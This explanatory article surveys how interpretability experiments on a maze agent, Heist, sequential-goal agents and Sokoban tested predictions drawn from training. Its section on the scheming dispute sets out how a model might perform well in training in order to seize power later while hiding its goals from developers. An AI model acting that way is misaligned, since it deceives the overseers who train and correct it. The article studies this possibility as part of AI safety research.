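# Cases where mechanistic findings tested training-based predictions about what networks learned

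## Two ways of knowing what a network has learned

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, from examples or by trial and error, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". One way to work out what a network has learned is to reason from its training: the data used, the behaviour rewarded and the solutions such a process tends to reach. The result is a *training-based prediction*. Another way is to examine the trained network, change parts of it and watch what happens, which can produce a *mechanistic finding*, a claim about what the network computes.

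A pupil learning multiplication shows the difference. Suppose a teacher drills the tables up to twelve times twelve for a term, and the pupil then gets full marks. The teacher may infer from the drilling that the pupil has memorised 144 answers. But the pupil's rough paper may show 7, 14, 28, 56 written next to 8 × 7, which suggests that the pupil found the answer by repeated doubling. Both methods give the right answers on the tables, but only doubling works for 16 × 7, which was not in the drills. Researchers call such questions *out of distribution*, meaning inputs of a kind that did not occur in training. The method a network has learned matters most on these inputs.

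Researchers have tried both approaches on an agent that solves mazes, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and a model that plays the board game Othello. They have also tried them on small networks that do modular (clock-face) arithmetic, networks that learn from sequences with a hidden source, a language model writing rhymes, and language models that became broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

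### How a thing came to be and how it works

These two kinds of knowledge correspond to a distinction that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon drew in 1984 between *etiological* explanation, which gives the causal history of a thing, and *constitutive* explanation, which describes the parts inside it and what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of a balloon that expands because somebody heated it (etiological) and because the molecules inside it now move faster and hit the rubber harder (constitutive). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses an example closer to learning, the memory of past episodes. One can ask how a child acquires this memory, through the growth of certain brain regions and talk with parents, or how a brain encodes an episode.

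Salmon worked mostly on etiological explanation. Carl Craver and other philosophers known as the new mechanists developed the constitutive kind, and they had to say which of the many things inside a system belong to the explanation. Much of what goes on in a cell, for example, has nothing to do with its firing. Craver borrowed an answer from interventionist theories of causation, which hold, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Researchers use almost the same idea in their experiments on networks.

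Either kind of knowledge can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that a drug trial can establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how the drug works. A training-based prediction uses a network's history to infer its parts. This inference can fail because one history may be compatible with several inner workings, as it was for the pupil. A complete description of the parts also doesn't explain why training produced them.

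Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this vocabulary to networks. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal-mechanistic, falsifiable explanations of what networks compute. They require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

### What training does

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its *weights*, adds the products in various combinations, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the numbers computed along the way, called *activations*, change with the input.

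Training starts from random weights and a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight *w*, *gradient descent* computes how a tiny change in *w* would alter the loss *L*, then replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time, which is why it is often called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment and receives *reward* for some outcomes instead of being given the correct outputs. Training shifts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

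The *transformer* is the network design behind today's language models. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Attention layers move information between positions, and the other layers work on each position separately. A language model usually learns by predicting the next token, with loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

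### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*. To test whether a network registers the tense of a sentence, a researcher runs many sentences through it, records the activations **h** at some layer, and fits a linear formula **w**·**h** + *b* to be positive for past tense and negative for present. If the formula works on new sentences, the activations contain the tense in an easily readable form.

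The network may not use that information, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed it did. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that this was a mistake, because a probe can recover information that doesn't help with the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe (here a small network, not a linear one) still recovered tense from the activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 80 to 83% for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from word vectors that had already been trained for other purposes. When the word vectors started from random values instead, accuracy fell to between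 60 and 63%.

A powerful probe may also learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one safeguard, which is to train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well there, its success on the real task is little evidence about the network. Even a well-controlled probe shows only a correlation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following a proposal by Harding, treat such a correlation as only one of three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation. A *world model* is an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data, which the network uses for its outputs. A probe can find the representation but cannot show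 that the network uses it.

Showing that a method is used requires an *intervention*. The pupil might have remembered that 8 × 7 is 56 and written the doublings afterwards for show. A teacher could test this by changing the 28 to 30 halfway through and seeing whether the answer becomes 60.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then fails at the task, the component probably mattered, but the failure may also come from giving later layers an odd value they never received in training. If nothing changes, the component may still have contributed, because other components can sometimes compensate for its removal.

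*Resampling* avoids the odd values, at least for the component being replaced. The researcher runs the network on another input, copies the component's activations from that run, and pastes them into the original run. If the output moves towards what the other input would have produced, this indicates that the component carries information that differs between the two inputs. Much depends on the choice of inputs, since comparing two sentences in the same tense can't show whether a component carries information about tense.

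*Steering* adds a chosen vector to a network's activations and checks whether the output shifts as expected. The vector might be the average difference between activations on cheerful text and on gloomy text. Steering can show that moving activations along a direction changes behaviour in a particular way, but the network may normally rely on something else, and a large enough vector will disrupt almost any behaviour.

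Researchers also combine probes with interventions, using the probe to decide what to erase or alter. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that earlier critics of this method had tested whether a network could be retrained to use an erased property. But explaining an existing network requires knowing whether it already uses the property. In very small networks, researchers can work out the algorithm more directly by reading the weights.

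### What people base their predictions on

The most obvious basis for a training-based prediction is the objective. If a network can't reach a low loss without certain information, then any network with a low loss has that information. This reasoning is sound, but the loss only constrains outputs on the training data, and many different settings of the weights can usually achieve a low loss.

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on the *inductive bias* of its architecture and training method, meaning their tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives an example from Ajeya Cotra in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A network trained to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another could sort by colour or by form, since both rules work perfectly in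 training. When the colours are then swapped, the network in practice sorts by colour.

Many predictions therefore appeal to simplicity. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that the word can mean several things, including the length of a program that would reproduce the network's algorithm and the number of weights the network uses to implement it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out the general form of a related argument, in which one should expect an X if a space holds many more Xs than Ys and nothing strongly favours Ys. Simplicity and counting can favour the same algorithm, because an algorithm that needs few weights leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it.

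People also use an agent's reinforcement history to predict what it has learned. Reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived, whether or not the designer intended it. In one experiment that Hubinger describes, an agent was trained to fetch a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level during training, and the agent learned to go right. *Goal misgeneralisation* is when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal on new inputs, after training in which that goal and the intended one coincided.

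Finally, the dynamics of training matter. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a solution whose parts help only in combination may be hard to reach even if it is simple. Hubinger contrasts high path dependence, in which similar training runs can produce very different networks, with low path dependence, in which they converge. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that had received further training on identical data but sometimes behaved quite differently on new tests. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited *grokking*, in which a network rapidly improves on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. He read this as convergence on one exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

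### The dispute over scheming

Hubinger used inductive biases to assess whether training would produce a *schemer*, which Carlsmith defines as a model that understands its training and performs well in it in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Observing the model during training does not help, because a schemer may behave exactly like a model that wants what its developers want. Hubinger assumed the model was a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained network that itself searches over options according to its own objective, and divided it into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and the objective that the planning serves. Any successful model needs the knowledge and the planning. An aligned model must also store a specification of what the developers want, or at least of where to find it, and that may be long. A schemer can have any long-term goal that is simple to specify,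 such as acquiring gold coins, and work out as it runs that pleasing the developers serves that goal for now. A bias towards simplicity therefore favours the schemer, especially when the developers' wishes are complicated, but a bias towards speed disfavours it, because the extra reasoning takes computation.

Carlsmith's counting argument is that only a few specific goals make a model perform well without scheming, while a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, so other things equal we should expect a schemer. He did not trust the strict version, which treats training as a random draw among high-scoring models. If schemers' goals outnumbered the rest by 2<sup>100</sup> to one, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half the remaining candidates, a hundred extra steps would cancel that advantage. He was persuaded by a looser version, that there seem to be many ways to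 end up with a schemer and no strong account of why training would avoid them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are produced by standard training methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, parodied the counting argument. Take a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Of all the functions that fit those examples, the share that also gets most other sums right is too small for standard software to compute. If every such function were equally likely, the network should fail on new sums, but it doesn't. They concluded that it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Defenders of the counting argument answered that one should count weight settings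 or programs instead of functions. Simple functions have far more of these, so the corrected count predicts that networks generalise. This seems right and weakens the parody, but it leaves the case for scheming dependent on a measure that nobody has worked out for goals.

Part of the disagreement concerns what is inside the network. Belrose and Pope expect a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, and they see "goal" as a label that observers put on the resulting behaviour. They reject the idea of a separate objective that feeds a general planner. Researchers can investigate whether trained agents contain such an objective, or plan at all, by studying agents far too simple to scheme.

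### Four questions for every case

It matters whether anyone made the prediction before the result was known, because afterward almost any finding can look like the natural product of training. In the same way, a teacher who has seen the student's rough paper will easily recall a lesson on doubling that explains it.

A mechanistic finding can distinguish between theories about what training teaches a network only if those theories predicted different outcomes.

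A finding tests a prediction only if it could have contradicted it. This rules out results from a flexible probe that recovers nearly any property from nearly any network, but includes results from an intervention with a specific expected effect, such as 60 in place of 56.

Each test of a prediction has one of four outcomes. A *confirmation* means the network does as predicted, on evidence that could have shown otherwise. A *refutation* means the network does something incompatible with the prediction. A *revision* means part of the prediction survives and part has to change, often because the network does the expected thing by unexpected means, or only some of the time. The case is *undecided* if the evidence fits both the prediction and its denial. Any claim about what a network uses remains undecided if the only evidence is a probe without an intervention.

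## The maze agent trained to find cheese

In one of the papers that named goal misgeneralisation, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The mazes came from Procgen, a collection of video games that generate new levels automatically. They measure between 3×3 and 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so only one shortest route joins any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. At every step, a network receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. The network has no memory of earlier steps.

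Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each with 3.5 million parameters, and varied the area in which the cheese could appear. The cheese was always on the top-right square for one network, on a random free square in the top-right 2×2 area for the next, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that reaching the cheese ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, and that each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Most later work concerns the network with the 5×5 area, which by the end of training reached the cheese in nearly every episode. The cheese was always near the top-right corner while this network trained, but researchers could place it anywhere afterwards.

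### What the training led people to expect

The simplest expectation is that the network learned a single wrong goal, going to the corner, and would walk past cheese that lay anywhere else. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later worked out when ordinary training allows this. Suppose the return from an episode (its total reward, with later rewards counting for less) lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the fraction of training mazes in which the agent can lose more than some amount *C* of return by heading for the corner, and suppose that it loses nothing by doing so in the others. Let ε be how far short of a perfect average return training may stop. If α ≤ ε, training can end with an agent that always heads for the corner, because it loses at most 1 in a fraction α of the mazes and so at most ε on average. If the mazes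 where it can lose more than *C* make up a larger fraction β after training, the agent can lose more than β*C* on average.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, since it leaves out inductive bias. It also fits the 5×5 network less well than it might seem, because the cheese in most of that network's training mazes was near the corner square but not on it. An agent that walked to the corner and stopped would usually have earned nothing. A commenter made this point in the discussion of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a post published seven months before the paper of the same name. A single goal that worked throughout training would have to be something like "go to the top-right region, then find the cheese".

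Another prediction comes from the training objective. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward of 10 that is *d* steps away counts as 10γ<sup>*d*</sup>, with γ slightly below 1. An agent that had learned to maximise discounted reward would always fetch the cheese. An agent that had also come to value the corner would choose the cheese whenever γ<sup>*c*</sup>*V* > γ<sup>*k*</sup>*U*, where *V* and *U* are the values of the cheese and the corner, and *c* and *k* are the numbers of steps to each. In both cases, the only distance that matters is the number of steps the agent must walk, so cheese just behind a wall is far away if the way round takes twenty steps.

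Alex Turner, who supervised the study of the network, expected something else. He and Quintin Pope, one of the critics of counting arguments in the previous section, had developed *shard theory*, which holds that reinforcement builds many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, and that each becomes active in situations like those in which reward arrived. The 5×5 network earned its rewards when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the top-right corner. Shard theory therefore predicts that the network will pursue both the cheese and the corner, and that the cheese will attract it less as the situation becomes less like training. Because the network receives a picture, cheese that looks near might attract the mouse even when the walk is long. The discounting account gives straight-line distance no role, so measuring the effect of that distance is a useful test.

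### Which way the mouse turns

When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse reached it in some mazes and headed for the top right in others. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner. In some mazes it reached neither. This behavior refutes the predictions that the 5×5 network would seek only the corner or only the cheese. The networks trained with cheese only in the top-right 1×1 or 2×2 squares did seek the corner as predicted, and ignored cheese outside the top-right region.

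To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues looked at *decision squares*, where the routes to the two diverge. They ran the 5×5 agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training area. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. The team then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three features of the maze. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Its predictions were correct in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, while always guessing "cheese" would be right about 71.4% of the time. All three features had negative weights, so a greater distance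 lowered the predicted probability that the mouse would reach the cheese.

The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, whereas dropping either of the other two lowered it by less than one point. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the mouse detours four squares to collect cheese near the corner. In another, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theory predicts this but simple discounting does not, because the comparison of *c* with *k* doesn't involve the cheese's position relative to the corner.

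The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese influences the mouse is weaker, although this was the effect Turner had proposed to test before the project began. Straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs and found that dropping straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. They downgraded it to a weakly supported influence, and Turner regretted having made it a headline result. Across the 13 networks from 3×3 to 15×15, the weights on the other two features were always negative, but the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three networks and positive in one.

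Grietzer and Turner later concluded that one surprising result in the March post was a statistical artefact. The post's analysis used a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner, and reached 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%. The team expected this feature to have a negative weight, since a mouse far from the corner is in a situation unlike those in which it used to find cheese. But the weight was positive, so a mouse farther from the corner was more likely to choose the cheese. One reader thought this natural because the mouse has less reason to go to the corner if it is a long walk away. An agent that discounted both targets would also behave this way. Another reader, Dan Braun, warned that even the sign of a weight can be misleading when features are correlated. Grietzer and Turner then found that the sign flipped depending on which other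 features they included, and that the feature on its own did no better than always guessing "cheese". The result is therefore not evidence against shard theory or for discounting.

Grietzer and Turner constructed a single, odder objective that might produce both of the strongly supported effects. In their hypothetical, the agent gains value every turn according to how near it is to the top right, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and has not learned that the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this explanation would hold up in detail but had not tested it. The behavioural results rule out simple versions of a single goal, but not complicated ones.

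A commenter also suspected that the network was too weak, and that a better learning algorithm would produce a pure cheese-finder. The commenter offered even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes after the same training. A member of the team replied that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned the training task, so the original had more capacity than it needed, and that even the 15×15 network sometimes went to the corner. This reply addresses the concern about size, but leaves open whether a better algorithm would produce a pure cheese-finder.

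### Following the cheese through the network

The network's layers are convolutional and slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel*, with one number for each region of the picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 whose positive activations appeared where the cheese was and moved with it. So far this is only a correlation, like the result of a successful probe.

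The researchers tested whether the 11 channels affect behaviour only by passing on the position of the cheese. They replaced the channels' activations with those from a run on a second maze. If the hypothesis is right, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is somewhere else, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The large gap supports the hypothesis, but the 11% indicates that the channels also carry some other information that affects behaviour.

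In a second, less favourable measurement, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese position not matched |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the hypothesis predicts, the position of the cheese mattered when the team replaced the cheese-tracking channels but not when it replaced random ones. But replacing the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese was in the same place, where the hypothesis predicts almost no effect. Turner admitted that the numbers were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The team suggested that it had picked channels with an unusually large influence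 on behaviour in general. When it compared channel 55, one of the 11, with a single channel from outside the group, channel 55 did have a larger effect, whether or not the cheese was in the same place. The average also gives equal weight to squares that the mouse rarely visits, so many trivial changes can hide a few important ones. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known.

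In the most direct test, the team wrote a false cheese position into the network. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen part of the maze, and let the rest of the computation run. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. A later section describes a comparable edit to the board inside the Othello model.

This control was only partial. To measure it, the team removed the cheese and calculated how readily the mouse would take the direct route to each square. For a route of *t* steps, they multiplied the probabilities of the *t* correct actions and took the *t*-th root, which gives a typical probability per step:

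*P* = (π<sub>1</sub> · π<sub>2</sub> · … · π<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates, because a mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the square after a wrong turn. Squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were the hardest to steer to. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also use the cheese's position in ways the team had not found.

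The team had found channel 55 by way of an earlier experiment. For a given maze, they recorded the activations at this layer with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without it, and took the difference as the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector at every later step:

new activations = activations − (activations at start with cheese − activations at start without cheese)

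At the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese, so it would not be surprising if the mouse ignored the cheese there. Elsewhere in the maze the activations are different and the terms no longer cancel. Even so, over 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. Adding the vector had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

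The team tried the same approach on the corner. They extended a maze so that its open squares reached farther into the top right, and took the difference in activations between the extended and the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They also did not find any channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese. The evidence from inside the network therefore confirms that a distinct, editable part of the computation steers the mouse to the cheese, but the evidence that the network also has a corner goal still comes mostly from the mouse's behavior.

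### How the forecasts fared

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described the training and asked readers to forecast what the team had found. He posted it less than two weeks before the results came out and promised to publish them whether or not they were impressive. The table lists some of the questions and the probabilities respondents assigned.

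| Claim | Probabilities given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The network plans over a single objective | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | The team concluded otherwise |
| It has several goals that depend on context | 15%, 20%, 60% | The team's conclusion |
| It has something weirder than either | 5%, 30%, 70%, 99% | Open; the mouse sometimes reaches neither target |
| It combines a cheese-seeking and a corner-seeking part | 60% to 85% | Broadly yes |
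| Some influence on its decisions has an obviously readable form | 50%, 65%, 90%, 90% | Yes, in channel 55 |
| Other things equal, the mouse is likelier to take cheese that is nearer the corner in a straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest factor |

Most respondents got the broad picture right, expecting a mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. Four gave a probability that the agent had a single objective, and three of them put it at 10% or less. The fourth put it at 80%, but also gave 85% to a combination of a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part. Sokoban, the subject of the next section, provided a much better test of whether a game-playing agent plans at all.

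The respondents did worse on details. One, who had already talked to the team about its results, thought the mouse might go for cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that, but Grietzer and Turner found the effect of distance was fairly smooth. The respondent who gave 90% to the straight-line distance between cheese and corner gave 92% to the number of steps between them, but that feature had the opposite sign in the full regression.

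Forecasts about steering had mixed success. One respondent was 75% confident that editing fewer than 10% of the activations could not get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. A team member later guessed, without calculating the rates, that editing about 11 activations would work about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. If that guess is right, the forecast was too pessimistic about the top left and correct about the bottom right. Another respondent was 75% confident that no such edit could steer the mouse to a range of places in at least three-quarters of mazes. The team achieved partial control, which does not settle this forecast because the question did not specify how many destinations count as a range.

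These forecasts are rare evidence of what people expected before they knew the answer, but they are less informative about theories of training because most respondents did not say which theory their numbers came from. One commenter asked forecasters to write down what they would expect both if a given assumption held and if it didn't. Otherwise, someone who is wrong can explain the error away and keep the assumption. The team's own record is also incomplete, since Turner wrote down many predictions during the project but, as he admitted, made none before he first moved the positive activations in channel 55.

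### A goal, or a belief about the cheese

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why they did not interpret it as encoding a belief about where the cheese is. The activations in channel 55 change when someone moves the cheese, as an agent's belief about its location should. One forecaster had drawn a similar distinction in advance, putting the probability of a readable influence on decisions at about 99% if detecting the cheese counted, and 15% if the influence had to appear near the network's output.

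The team replied that the channels do more than repeat the same information. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 has a very different effect, apparently only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel may therefore trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The team also explained that by "motivation" it meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a location that tracks the cheese, including any channel that supplies that location. On this view, any motivation must consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation individually.

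The commenter accepted this last point but said that editing beliefs would be a poor way to control an agent that makes complicated plans, because it might respond unpredictably to a false belief. Editing its values, if it has any that researchers can locate, might work better. The team agreed but said that it was not mainly interested in this kind of control.

The evidence on channel 55 favours the commenter's view, because every edit to the channel has the kind of effect that false information about the cheese would have. Subtracting the cheese vector also produces the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture in many mazes, but not all. The differences between channels show that later layers use their information about the cheese in different ways, which is compatible with the commenter's view.

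Researchers could test whether channels that track the cheese encode a belief about its location or a goal by training a new network on mazes with coloured borders. When the border is green, the mouse would earn a reward for reaching the cheese. When it is red, the mouse would incur a penalty for touching the cheese and have to reach an exit instead. The researchers would then look for channels that track the cheese and write a false position into them. If the channels encode a belief about location, the mouse should approach the false position when the border is green and avoid it when the border is red. If they encode a goal, the mouse should approach it in both cases, and the channels should not respond to real cheese when the border is red. Another commenter proposed subtracting the cheese vector at one layer after another in the existing network. As long as a layer is still decoding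 the picture, the subtraction should have the same effect as hiding the cheese. The network has presumably begun to choose its moves at the layer where the subtraction stops working.

The same problem arises with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour cannot settle what an agent's goals are, partly because a failure may reflect a lack of ability. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a text grid. In a version with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. It may have acquired a second goal, or it may have represented the key as something it would need. Probes of its activations recovered a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can therefore compare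 a move with the goal's represented position as well as its actual one, but probes alone cannot establish that the model acts on the map.

### More targets and longer histories

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. After a smaller network had learned the game, researchers tested it in mazes without locks, where it could go directly to any object. It still went to the blue key first about 93% of the time, as it had to in training. The same channels in the network responded to all the objects, at different overall levels. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time.

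This edit contains no information about where anything is, so it can't work by giving the agent a false belief about location. It may change the agent's goals, or it may give the agent a false belief about its progress. The average activation in these channels rises during a normal game as the agent collects each object, so raising it artificially may imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone.

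Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, worked on predicting an agent's preferences from its training. They trained 298 agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different target, and in many cases the maze also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agents had never pursued in training.

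These agents chose between objects fairly consistently. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for every object using three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the clear-cut cases among the rest. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so the agents were not simply pursuing whatever resembled their latest target. Shape usually mattered more than colour, in contrast to Cotra's example in the previous section, where the network sorted by colour. But the preference for shape over colour depended on which shape the agent was trained on. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

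To predict these preferences, they devised a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network, with its 4.8 million parameters, by a list **w** of ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them. A vector **φ** records an object's colour and shape, and the object's value is *v* = **φ**·*S***w**, where the matrix *S* captures how readily agents learn each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. With one object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent goes to it is *p* = e<sup>*v*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*v*</sup>). Simulated training adjusts **w** by gradient ascent to increase *p* + τ*h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) is largest when the agent is undecided and τ sets how much this term counts. Without distractors, the process settles when the target's value reaches 1/τ. If **w**<sub>0</sub> is the list before a stage of training, the list after it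 is

**w** = **w**<sub>0</sub> + [(1/τ − **φ**·*S***w**<sub>0</sub>) / |*S*<sup>T</sup>**φ**|²] *S*<sup>T</sup>**φ**

This is the smallest change to **w** that gives the target the value 1/τ, so the agent keeps much of what it learned in the first stage. The formula also explains another pattern in the data, that the agent learns little about the second target's new feature if that target shares a feature with the first. The shared feature already gives the target a high value when the second stage begins, so **w** barely moves.

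For example, if training starts from a list of zeros and uses a red cross, the formula with Brown and Young's fitted numbers gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%. This reproduces the preference for crosses.

The method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, which Brown and Young fitted to observed preferences. The predictions therefore depend on how other agents behaved as well as on the training history. To test whether the predictions carry over to new kinds of training, Brown and Young fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. They measured error by the divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the last stage and 0.378 for assigning equal probability to every outcome.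 When they fitted it to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well on the full data, with an error of 0.153 against 0.151. Most of the method's success therefore comes from knowing which targets an agent trained on rather than their order.

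These results support shard theory's claim that an agent's history of reinforcement predicts what it will pursue, at least for one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. But Brown and Young tested only behaviour. They did not look inside their agents for anything that corresponds to the ten numbers, and an agent could make the predicted choices without computing a value for each object. To find out whether the agents compute these values, researchers would have to locate and change the activations that respond to a cross, as Mini and colleagues did for the cheese, and check whether the agent's preferences shift by the amount the formula predicts.

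## The Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In the mouse's maze, a wrong turn could be undone by walking back. Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

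Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 computer-generated levels. Each level is a 10×10 grid, including an outer ring of walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target, and a little for every step. The training was *model-free*, meaning the agent had no explicit model of the game to simulate moves with and no built-in planning procedure.

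### Reasons to expect heuristics or search

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually associate planning with agents that have an explicit model. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its game and uses it to compare sequences of moves by their predicted results. On this view, a model-free agent should learn *heuristics*, rules that lead straight from a situation to an action, such as pushing a box onto any target next to it. Guez and colleagues hypothesized instead that an ordinary network could learn its own planning procedure if it was flexible enough.

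Five months later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave general reasons why training might produce networks that search. Under its definition, a mesa-optimiser must have both a search process and an objective represented inside the network.

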